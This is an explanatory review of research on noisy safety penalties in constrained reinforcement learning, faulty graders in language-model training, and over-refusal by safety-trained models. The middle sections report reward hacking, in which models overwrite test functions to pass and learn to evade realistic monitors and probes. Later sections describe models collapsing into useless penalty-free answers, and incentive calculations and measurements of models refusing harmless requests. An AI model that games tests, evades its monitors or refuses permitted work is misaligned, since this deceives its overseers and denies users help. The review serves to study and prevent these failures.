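Results also depend heavily on the implementation. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on PointButton1. One earned 70 per cent of PPO's reward with costs at 3.0 times the limit, while another earned 3 per cent with costs at 3.3 times the limit. The task and method were the same, so neither a strict limit nor a noisy task explains the gap.

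### Three safety critics on one task

A *safety critic* predicts future cost. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argued in *Safe But Not Sorry* that poor predictions from these critics make agents overcautious, and compared three kinds of safety critic.

The plain critic learns by the update rule above. A conservative critic has an extra training term that pushes its cost estimates up, so that it is less likely to overlook a danger. Bethell and colleagues proposed an uncertainty-aware critic, which varies the strength of this extra term from one example to the next. The strength is

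log(1 + u)

doubled when the predicted cost is above the batch average. The score u measures how much the critic's parameters would shift in response to the example, which is high where the critic has little data. A further step takes the most uncertain examples and trains the critic on made-up costs, interpolated from nearby examples that it predicts with confidence.

On CarButton2, with a cost limit of 5, they found the following averages during training:

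| Agent | Reward | Cost | Cost per point of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 7.51 ± 0.67 | 10.30 ± 3.32 | 1.37 |
| Plain safety critic | 2.48 ± 3.32 | 4.04 ± 4.46 | 1.63 |
| Conservative critic | 6.45 ± 2.44 | 6.49 ± 3.19 | 1.01 |
| Uncertainty-aware critic | 7.69 ± 0.62 | 6.32 ± 2.23 | 0.82 |

Of the four agents, only the plain critic's met the cost limit, but it did so by doing less. It incurred more cost per point of reward than the agent with no safety training. The uncertainty-aware critic's agent kept all of the reward and cut the cost by almost two fifths, but still exceeded the limit.

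The spreads overlap, however. The full paper, *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025), describes them as standard errors over five runs. If so, the reward gap between the plain and uncertainty-aware critics is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the difference in cost between the conservative and uncertainty-aware critics is negligible.

Bethell and colleagues also ran each agent ten times after training. The plain critic's agent never pressed the right button, earned 0.11 points and incurred no cost. It had learned the task earlier in training but had largely stopped succeeding by about the 1,000th episode. The uncertainty-aware agent succeeded every time and the conservative one eight times, at average costs of 13.6 and 14.1. Both costs are well above the limit of 5 but less than half the unconstrained agent's 31.3. RCPO, a method that subtracts the multiplied cost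 from the reward, succeeded three times and was apparently no safer than the unconstrained agent. Its average cost was 101.8, although this varied enormously between runs.

Inactivity is a surprising result under a cost limit. A robot with no cost is 5 points below the limit after every episode, so the multiplier should fall to zero, removing the penalty that discourages the robot from trying again. The safety critic also screens actions, which may explain the inactivity. If it predicts a cost above 0.3, the program tries random variations of the action and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. A critic that overestimates danger could therefore keep a robot inactive even with a multiplier of zero. But an agent with a PID-controlled multiplier (explained below) also ended with no successes and no cost, so the screening may be only part of the explanation.

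Bethell and colleagues blame badly shaped cost estimates. Overestimating costs by the same amount everywhere doesn't change the policy update, but if a critic blurs the edge of a hazard, the robot can't learn which way to steer. So they mapped each critic's predicted costs on a different task, CarGoal2, and compared the slopes with those of the true map. The mean squared error was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for theirs.

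These errors don't predict how well the agents did. On the same task, the conservative critic's agent earned more than the plain critic's (8.65 points against 7.54) and had a slightly lower cost, although its slope error was more than three times as large. The conservative critic was also the best of the three at distinguishing hazardous areas from safe ones, which may matter more.

None of the experiments varied the noise. The simulator reported every cost exactly, and the critics differed in how they learned from those costs. The results therefore show that the choice of critic can make a working agent inactive, but not how much noise would have the same effect. The better critic also took longer to train, at about 20 hours per run on the button tasks compared with 12 for the other methods.

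### Errors that make danger look safe

Noise in a critic can also make a robot act unsafely. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, by Shiqing Gao and colleagues, describes a bias towards underestimating costs, the counterpart of the maximisation bias that makes Q-learning overestimate rewards. A learner trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is probably too low.

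For example, suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 6 in three cases out of four and 14 in the fourth, so it averages 8, which is 2 below the true cost. The critic then uses that 8 as a target for earlier situations, so the error spreads backwards along the robot's path.

Gao and colleagues checked this by running each policy for 1,000 episodes and comparing the true average cost with the critic's prediction. For both CPO and a PID-controlled multiplier, the critics underestimated costs throughout training in all the environments shown. This bias can explain why constrained methods so often break their limits during training, because the robot learns to take dangerous shortcuts whose predicted costs are too low.

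Their remedy gives the critic a memory of unsafe states from recent episodes and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The extra cost grows while the critic underestimates costs and shrinks once the critic overestimates them. Over six random seeds per method, this reduced violations, with rewards similar to or better than those of other methods. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate worked worse. It lowered the reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

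The same random errors can therefore cause both problems. The robot corrects underestimates of danger more readily than overestimates because of the hot stove effect, so we might expect noise to cause extra violations early in training and leave some unnecessary avoidance at the end. No experiment here tested that sequence, and the persistent underestimates that Gao and colleagues measured suggest that new errors appear about as fast as the robot corrects old ones. They also note that their simulated costs had no noise, but real ones may. For noisy costs, they suggest remembering a state only if its expected total cost over many steps is high, so that one bad reading matters less.

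### Fixed weights and learned multipliers

An unlucky batch can't change a fixed penalty weight. Noise still affects the policy updates and the critic, but the robot's overall caution doesn't swing from batch to batch. However, the designer has to find the right weight. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the right weight ten times larger, and that the balance between reward and cost can also shift during training. A weight that is too high permanently reduces the reward.

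A learned multiplier finds the weight by itself but also responds to noise, and its step size determines how much. Take the office robot whose furniture bumps varied between rounds with a standard deviation of 20. With a step size of 0.1 and one round per update, a typical unlucky round raises the multiplier by 2. If the method divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, as theirs does, the weight on the task reward then drops from 1 to a third. With a step size of 0.001, the same round lowers that weight only to 0.98. (The floor at zero can also hold a noisy multiplier up when the robot is well within its limit.)

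A small step size also causes problems, because the multiplier reacts too late. The robot breaks the limit for many batches while the multiplier rises, then becomes overcautious while the multiplier falls. Stooke and colleagues saw such swings, or overshoots that took a long time to settle, in most Safety Gym environments. In one Doggo task, larger step sizes eliminated the swings but also reduced the reward. In another, their plot showed a fast multiplier jumping between its extremes, so at times the robot was learning almost nothing about its task.

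### PID control

Their solution came from engineering. A *PID controller*, of the kind that regulates temperatures in industry, combines three responses to an error. The multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

where Δ is the latest measured cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of those differences (which can't fall below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost fell. The K's are adjustable strengths. The usual multiplier has only the middle term. The first term makes the multiplier react at once when the robot breaks the limit and relax at once when it stops, and the third resists sudden rises in cost.

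In the tests by Stooke and colleagues, adding the first term removed most of the swings and kept rewards high over a wide range of step sizes. At a moderate step size, the multiplier stayed fairly steady despite noisy measurements. The robot could now stay within its limit without a very fast multiplier, which would have lowered its reward.

PID control does not remove noise, though, and its third term can turn noise into bias because it counts rises in measured cost and ignores falls. If the true cost is constant and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this term still averages 0.56σ. With σ = 20 and K_D = 0.1, it adds about 1.1 to the expression for λ before the cut-off at zero. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the first and third terms over time to allow for noisy estimates, which reduces this bias but slows the response.

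Later comparisons were less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between a PID-controlled multiplier and an ordinary one, even after a lot of tuning. Ji and colleagues wrote that PID control reduced the share of strongly unsafe results during training. But in their final results for 20 navigation tasks, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier broke the cost limit in 11 tasks, while PPO with an ordinary multiplier broke it in 6. The PID version also had a slightly lower average reward, at 30 per cent of plain PPO's, compared with 36 per cent for the ordinary multiplier.

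*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* tested different strengths of the first term, set by K_P, on a robot that had to run while using little battery power. The target was to exceed the power budget in at most 2 per cent of episodes. Raising K_P to 600 reduced the rate to about 4 per cent, but from 1,200 upwards the rate rose again and the reward collapsed.

### A limit on rare violations

Rohan Tangri and Jan-Peter Calliess, who wrote that paper, designed a method called Canary for limits on rare events. It requires the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a limit ℓ to stay below a small threshold ε. Since counting violations is so noisy, Canary estimates the mean μ and variance σ² of the total cost and uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and a mean below ℓ:

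probability of exceeding ℓ ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

The method keeps the right-hand side below ε. For ε = 0.02, that means keeping the average cost at least 7 standard deviations below the limit.

If 1 per cent of episodes are violations, a direct count over 100 episodes depends on about one of them. The mean and variance use every episode that has any cost, which may be all 100, so they can stay reliable even when violations are very rare. In the antique vase example, nearly every episode has zero cost, so Canary would have the same problem as a direct count.

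Tangri and Calliess ran 30 random seeds per method on three tasks with ε = 0.02: the running task with a power budget, a version of PointGoal1, and a small frozen lake with icy tiles to avoid. CVaR-CPO is a version of CPO that limits the average cost of the worst 2 per cent of episodes.

| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs that met the 2% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | PPO, unconstrained | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
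| Running | CPO, counting violations | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Running | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Running | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | PPO, unconstrained | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO, counting violations | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Frozen lake | PPO, unconstrained | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake | CPO, counting violations | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
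| Frozen lake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| Frozen lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

On every task, Canary had the lowest violation rate but earned less reward than CPO and CVaR-CPO. Its violation rate also varied least once training had settled. In the running task, CPO missed the target by one percentage point. Canary violated the limit a tenth as often as the target allowed and earned 40 per cent of CPO's reward, so it gave up more reward than was necessary to meet the target. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the target in as many runs as Canary and earned somewhat more on average, though its reward varied a lot between runs.

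Most of this excess caution comes from the inequality, which has to allow for the worst possible distribution. A margin of about 2 standard deviations would be enough if total costs were normally distributed, but they were far from normal. In the running task, the trained robots typically kept a margin of 6 standard deviations below the limit, where a normal distribution would give about one violation in a billion episodes. The actual rate was about one in 500, so a method that assumed normal costs would have badly underestimated the risk.

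Canary deals with noise from having too few episodes, but it would worsen the effects of noise from a faulty detector. Suppose the limit is 150 and a robot's total cost has a true standard deviation of 10, so Canary lets the average cost rise to 80. If the detector adds independent, zero-mean error with a standard deviation of 10 to each episode's total, the measured standard deviation rises to 14.1 and the highest permitted average falls to 51. The robot must then sacrifice more task performance, even though its true costs vary no more than before.

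## Language models trained with deliberately faulty graders

None of the robot experiments varied the error in the training signal while keeping everything else the same. Researchers who train language models can do this, because a program can check a sum or run code against tests. They start with an exact grader, corrupt a known share of its verdicts, train a model on the corrupted verdicts, and test the model with the exact grader. Most of these experiments corrupt the reward for the task, but one corrupts a penalty, so it is the most directly relevant to noisy safety penalties.

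### A cheating penalty with flipped labels

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid Python. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, so the model could cheat by writing its own function with the same name, which replaced the real one. Without a penalty, the model was cheating by the end of all ten training runs.

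They then subtracted 3 points from every answer that a monitor flagged as cheating. Two monitors were realistic. One was a much larger language model that judged the answers, and the other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. The remaining monitors were simulated by a program that flipped some of the true labels at random, leaving 90, 70 or 50 per cent of them correct. They ran each setup with ten random seeds.

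Among the simulated monitors, higher accuracy meant less cheating and better programming. Those with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy also matched or beat realistic monitors of the same or higher accuracy on both measures. During training, the model learned to cheat in ways the realistic monitors missed, but it could not do the same with the simulated monitors because their errors were random flips with no pattern to learn.

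Accuracy alone is a loose basis for this comparison, because monitors with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. The simulated monitor caught 70 per cent of cheats, while the probe caught only 51 per cent before training, so the probe was at a disadvantage from the start. The judge is a better comparison because it caught 67 per cent. It also wrongly flagged only 3.5 per cent of honest answers, while the simulated monitor wrongly flagged 30 per cent. The judge should have been the better deterrent, so its failure is good evidence that errors with a pattern did more damage than random ones.

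### What cheating and honest work earn

Wong and colleagues compared the average rewards for cheating and honest work under the 90 per cent monitor, and we can write their comparison for any accuracy a. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points and the monitor catches it with probability a, so cheating is worth

3.5 − 3a

When cheating began to spread, the model was solving about 35 per cent of problems honestly. An honest attempt therefore earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3, or 1.55 points, before penalties. The monitor wrongly flags it with probability 1 − a, so honest work is worth

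1.55 − 3(1 − a) = 3a − 1.45

At 90 per cent accuracy, cheating is worth 0.8 points and honest work is worth 1.25. The two are worth the same at 82.5 per cent, and honest work is worth more above that.

The monitor's break-even accuracy is 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems the model solves. A model that solves half of them has an incentive to be honest if the monitor is more than 75 per cent accurate, while for one that solves a fifth the threshold is 90 per cent. In the experiments, easier problems did reduce cheating, with or without a monitor.

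### When giving up pays

We can extend this calculation by adding the option to refuse, which Wong and colleagues did not include. A refusal earns nothing, and the monitor never flags it. The table compares cheating and honest work at the original penalty and at twice that penalty. Refusing is worth 0 at both penalties.

| Monitor accuracy | Cheating, penalty 3 | Honest work, penalty 3 | Cheating, penalty 6 | Honest work, penalty 6 |
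|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | −1.90 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 1.10 | 0.95 | −1.30 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 60% | 1.70 | 0.35 | −0.10 | −0.85 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −1.45 |

At the original penalty, refusing is never the best option, because cheating always earns at least half a point. At the doubled penalty, honest work is worth 6a − 4.45, where a is the monitor's accuracy. Refusing then beats honest work when accuracy is below about 74 per cent, and beats cheating when it is above about 58 per cent. A designer whose model cheats under a monitor that is 70 per cent accurate might well double the penalty, which would stop the cheating but also give the model a reason to refuse the work.

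Refusal is the better strategy here because of the average penalty on honest work, which is the penalty multiplied by the false-alarm rate. Honest work becomes a loss once that average exceeds 1.55 points. An exact monitor never causes this, however heavy its penalty, and neither do frequent false alarms if the penalty is light enough.

The result also depends on the monitor never flagging a refusal. If it flipped the labels of refusals as often as those of other answers, refusing would also lose 6(1 − a) points, and honest work would stay 1.55 points ahead whatever the monitor's accuracy. The simulated monitors flipped labels regardless of the answer, so no type of answer was free of penalties. Their results therefore can't show whether random false alarms would drive a model towards a penalty-free answer if there were one.

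A realistic monitor can leave some useless answers unpenalised, and training can then reinforce them. Wong and colleagues also tried doubling the probe's penalty and scaling it so that more suspicious answers lost more points. In 40 per cent of those runs the model degenerated, meaning it got fewer than about 6 per cent of answers right, less than half its starting rate, without cheating in the usual way. In a typical case, nearly all the flagged answers were false alarms, and most answers in a group scored below zero. A few useless answers avoided the penalty and so scored better than other wrong answers. Training made them more common until they replaced all other answers.

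The most common useless answer was a short, valid program that made no attempt at the problem, such as a function that returned its own input. It kept the half point for valid Python, so giving up was worth about 0.5 points. If the penalty in the calculation above were doubled, an option worth 0.5 points would beat both cheating and honest work at any accuracy between 50 and 82.5 per cent.

These collapses show that a penalty can destroy an ability, but random error is unlikely to have caused them. The graded penalty reduced the reward for nearly every answer, and its average size was close to the reward for a correct one. The probe's mistakes were also systematic, and the model's activations had shifted strongly in the direction that lowered the probe's score. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed this way, and two of those collapses followed a change to the task reward.

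A strong penalty can work well if the detector is accurate. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with prompts that encouraged shortcuts such as rewriting the tests. Their detector's inputs included the model's internal activations. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent, and the model kept producing honest, correct solutions.

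False alarms may also do little damage if they carry no penalty. In another of Wong and colleagues' experiments, a model answered patients' medical questions and could gain by agreeing with their mistaken suggestions. The best probe setup wrongly flagged 48 per cent of acceptable answers on a separate test set, but it only dropped flagged answers from training, so the model gained nothing by avoiding flags. Together with easier training questions, this filtering cut harmful agreement by 22 percentage points and lowered performance by only about 1 point.

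### When a faulty grader reverses learning

The other experiments corrupt the task reward, so a grading mistake gives points to a wrong answer or withholds them from a correct one. *Rate or Fate?* derives how faulty such a grader can be before training stops working.

Suppose the grader accepts a share TPR of correct answers and a share FPR of wrong ones. (These are the true and false positive rates. "Positive" means accepted here, so a false positive is an undeserved reward, whereas a penalty's false positive is an undeserved charge.) On average, a correct answer earns TPR − FPR more than a wrong one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is

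(TPR − FPR) / σ

In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, let p be the probability of a wrong answer. Training then changes p at the rate

−η × (TPR − FPR) / σ × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of TPR − FPR decides the direction. If it is above zero, wrong answers become rarer. At zero, only chance moves the model, and below zero the model learns to be wrong. In this theory, noise above the threshold slows learning without changing where it ends. A grader with TPR − FPR = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as an exact one.

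The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for 1,410 updates, with five runs per setting. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of the test problems before training.

| TPR − FPR | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
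| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The reversal occurred where the theory predicted. The theory also predicts that noisy runs eventually catch up, but this remains untested because every noisy run was still behind when training stopped.

The two graders with a difference of 0.3 gave different results, which the formula may explain. When the model answers a prompt correctly 13 per cent of the time, 87 per cent of its answers are wrong, so a grader that accepts 70 per cent of wrong answers makes the rewards vary a great deal and increases σ. Learning would begin at about a quarter of its normal speed. With the grader that rejects 70 per cent of correct answers, learning would begin at about half its normal speed. Late in training, this second grader should slow learning more than the first, because most answers are then correct and wrongful rejections cause most of the variation.

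In this theory, noise can also lower final accuracy if training includes GRPO's usual pull towards the model's starting point. Training then settles where the reward signal balances that pull. Noise weakens the signal, so the model ends up closer to where it started.

### The same error rate, grouped differently

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems, each with three tests. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed all the pass/fail test verdicts on a prompt at once. At reversal rates up to 20 per cent, the trained model's average score was within 1 percentage point of the score without noise. The loss was about 2 points at 30 per cent and substantial from 40 per cent upwards.

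These figures come from three to six runs per setting and only 90 test problems. At a noise rate of 20 per cent, the 95 per cent interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the noise could have lowered scores by more than the average loss. A small check on graduate-level science questions also showed little change, with scores of 0.600 without noise and 0.603 at a rate of 30 per cent, from one run each.

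Models tolerate this kind of noise because reversing the grades for a whole group also reverses every comparison within it. If each group has probability r of being reversed, the expected update is 1 − 2r times the normal one, ignoring GRPO's limits on large updates. At a reversal rate of 10 per cent, the expected update has the same direction as normal and 80 per cent of the size.

Flipping answers or tests independently has a different effect, because it changes which answers look best within a group. Plesner and colleagues compared four arrangements at a rate of 10 per cent, and the table gives the best test score for each.

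| What the program flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact grader) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every test on every answer to a prompt | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every answer to a prompt | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test on one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

This experiment comes closer than most to changing random error without changing the average. An answer with a given true score has the same average reward in all four noisy rows, so the differences between them must come from how the errors fall within a group. Compared with the exact grader, independent errors lowered performance by 3 to 5 points and shared errors by about 1. Most noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but independent errors did more harm in both models. Neither model collapsed or stopped attempting the task.

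### Errors that a model can learn

The results changed when Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter model as the judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave rose. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. They did only one training run with each judge.

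Egashira and colleagues tested such errors under tighter control. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. Both models initially got about 20 per cent of answers right, and training with an exact grader raised this to about 90 per cent. Moderate random grading errors delayed learning but left final performance about the same. They then added grading errors with a simple pattern.

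In one test, the grader accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but their accuracy stopped improving once every answer earned the reward, because they had nothing left to learn from. In another, the grader accepted any answer containing "python". The models began writing imitation code and inventing its output, and almost every answer became wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6 per cent with the exact grader, 64.3 per cent with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent with "python".

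The effect of rewarding a phrase depends on how common it is and on the quality of the answers that contain it. Egashira and colleagues measured whether, before training, answers containing a given phrase were better or worse than average. Rewarding a common phrase that tended to appear in worse answers led to collapse, while rewarding one that tended to appear in better answers led to a plateau. Rewarding a rare phrase that tended to appear in bad answers usually did no harm, because the model used it less and less as it learned the task.

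The grader's overall error rate predicted the result poorly. When the grader accepted answers close to the true value on either side, accuracy plateaued. Accepting only the close answers above the true value, or only those below it, halved the range of accepted errors but gave worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B. With a one-sided range, the model apparently learned to overestimate or underestimate.

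Systematic rejection was much less damaging than systematic acceptance. The most extreme grader rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. They could improve because a correct answer can take many forms, and the grader accepted some of them. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model could not improve in a domain where the grader rejected every answer.

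Natural errors in a grader can be systematic without being easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained the same small coding model on 250 problems with two different sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per problem and consistently passed some wrong programs, while the replacement had about a hundred per problem. After 400 updates, with five runs per set, the model trained on the weaker tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems, and the analysis ruled out a gap above 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence.

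The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the stronger tests and found that about 48 per cent were genuinely wrong. But the share of these wrong programs did not grow during training. The model was already writing them before training began, and their mistakes were varied, with no common trick for it to learn. The share did not grow in two other model families either. All the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so a more capable one might still find something to exploit.

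### Why the studies disagree

Other studies report losses that seem harder to reconcile with "good enough". Gupta and Joshi list several in their survey. Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as the answer key, and the trained model ended 9 points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In work by Cai and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 73.9 to 43.9 per cent on a general science test. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from purely random flips.

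Gupta and Joshi's distinction between errors a model can exploit and errors it can't explains most of the disagreement. Treating a model's own wrong answers as correct is a harmful kind of systematic error because it rewards mistakes the model already tends to make. In Egashira and colleagues' "python" test, the model could also produce the errors at will. The studies that found models tolerant of grader errors mostly used random flips.

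The studies of random error disagree somewhat, partly because the errors hit whole groups in some and single answers in others, as in the table above, and partly because they use different models. In a study by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when the grader reversed its rewards on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where TPR − FPR is still 0.4. The theory behind the threshold predicts only slower learning at that value, so being above the threshold doesn't guarantee success.

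Noise caused only part of the losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO*; the training method also contributed. The runs had a fixed length, pulled the model towards its starting point, and lacked the usual limit on how far one update can move it. Restoring that limit raised the score under noise by about 6 points in a short test.

Real graders tend to err in one direction. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, a grader based on fixed rules rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language-model grader accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones. Errors can also be concentrated in one part of a task. One grader that worked without an answer key rejected 49 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter. A study that flips verdicts at the same rate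 on every problem would not measure the effect of such a pattern.

### From faulty rewards to faulty penalties

To apply these results to safety penalties, we have to match the errors by their effects. Rejecting a correct answer corresponds to penalising harmless behaviour, since both take reward away from something good, and accepting a wrong answer corresponds to missing a harmful act. The collapses in the arithmetic experiments happened because graders accepted wrong answers, so they are mainly evidence of the danger of penalties that a model can evade. The worry that noisy penalties make models timid concerns the opposite error, which mostly delayed learning in the same experiments.

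Unlike a false penalty, a wrong rejection normally leaves the model no worse off than giving up, because a rejected answer earns nothing. For the programming model that solves 35 per cent of problems, a grader that wrongly rejected 30 per cent of correct answers would slow learning, but an honest attempt would still be worth about 1.2 points. A penalty of 6 points that wrongly hit 30 per cent of honest attempts would make each one worth −0.25, so the model would do better to refuse and score zero.

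The TPR − FPR threshold for graders therefore does not carry over to penalties. A monitor that is right 70 per cent of the time catches 70 per cent of cheats and flags 30 per cent of honest answers. The difference is 0.4, well above the threshold of zero for a grader, but with the doubled penalty the model still gets more reward for refusing than for working honestly. The threshold for penalties depends on the penalty weight and on the other actions available to the model.

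A faulty task reward can also teach a model to do nothing, by reinforcing inaction rather than penalizing attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Li in which a language-model judge sometimes accepted, and so rewarded, empty answers. Five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers.

The effects of noise on learning speed should carry over better to safety penalties, because GRPO works with the combined score and treats noise in a penalty like noise in a reward. Independent errors on single answers should again do more harm than errors shared by a whole group. Models should also learn to avoid the features that trigger false penalties, as Qwen did when it switched to Chinese. But if a harm classifier penalizes every useful answer about, say, medicines and never penalizes refusals, rewording won't help, and refusing becomes the model's best way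 to avoid the penalty.

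## Harmless requests refused by safety-trained language models

*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai, Pan and colleagues, introduced a widely cited way to use a harm classifier in training a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to earn high scores from it. Safe RLHF trains the reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate *cost model*, which is the harm classifier, on comparisons of harmlessness.

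The reward model and the cost model each score an answer once it is complete. The language model trains on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ), and a further term discourages it from moving far from its starting point. Between updates to the language model, the program adjusts the multiplier λ using a moving average of recent cost scores. Averaging reduces the effect of unlucky batches but doesn't correct the cost model's systematic errors.

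A good cost model charges a refusal almost nothing, so refusing is close to a penalty-free option, like the office robot's charging dock.

Whether false positives make refusing the better choice depends on where they fall. Suppose a useful answer scores 2 points, a refusal scores 0 and a flagged answer loses 6. If the classifier wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless answers, spread evenly, the average penalty is 0.18 points and answering is always better. If the overall rate is still 3 per cent but all the mistakes fall on the 5 per cent of questions that concern medicines, the classifier flags 60 per cent of those answers. The average penalty on them is then 3.6 points, so the model scores higher by refusing every question about medicines.

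### Errors by topic and errors by wording

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derived the policy that scores best under Safe RLHF's objective. (They use it to choose among a frozen model's answers, not to train one.) For a fixed λ, the probability of an answer is proportional to

starting probability × exp((r − λc)/β)

where r is the reward, c is the cost and β sets how strongly training pulls the model towards its starting point. If the cost model overcharges every useful answer on a topic by b, the odds of a refusal grow by a factor of exp(λb/β).

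This factor rises quickly. With λ = 1.5 and β = 0.5, consider a topic that the model would refuse 0.1 per cent of the time under an accurate cost model. If the cost model overestimates the topic's cost by 1, the refusal rate rises to 2 per cent, and if it overestimates by 2, the rate rises to 29 per cent. Underestimating the cost of other topics doesn't compensate. If the cost model overestimates half of such topics by 2 and underestimates the other half by 2, its average error is zero, but the overall refusal rate rises to about 14 per cent, because a rate already near zero can't fall much.

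Errors that differ between wordings of the same answer have the opposite effect, because the model can move towards the wordings with the lowest penalties. If these errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the odds of a refusal shrink by a factor of exp(λ²s²/2β²), or about 3 for s = 0.5. Real training only approaches this ideal policy and may not find the least penalized wordings. Still, the formula suggests that over-refusal depends on whether a classifier's errors vary with the topic or the phrasing. A multiplier can also spread the effect of an error on one topic, because an excessive penalty there raises the average penalty, which then raises λ for every topic.

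### A cost model that flagged almost everything

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to sensitive words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The cost model gave a harm score of 0.80 to the answer that this is impossible without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith.

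Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem of refusing harmless requests to training the cost model on comparisons. When the model compares two harmless answers, it still has to give one the higher cost. A set of k answers yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels that state whether an answer is harmful, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. They constructed a case with five answers, and so ten comparisons, in which an answer labelled safe gets an unsafe score.

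On 1,000 random prompts, the cost model passed only 94 of the Safe RLHF model's answers, while people confirmed that at least 714 were safe. The cost model flagged at least 628 safe answers, or 88 per cent of them. People rated 667 of the 714 safe answers as helpful, so training on such scores did not make the model refuse nearly everything.

A likely reason is that the cost model also penalized refusals. For example, it gave a harm score of 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". If the cost model penalizes nearly every answer, the language model gains little by refusing, so a high false positive rate does not necessarily cause over-refusal.

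### How often current models refuse harmless requests

For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 test prompts in August 2026 to six models in commercial use. A reply counted as a refusal only if two other language models both judged it to be one. The table gives the percentage refused for four sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

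| Test set | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PHTest | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
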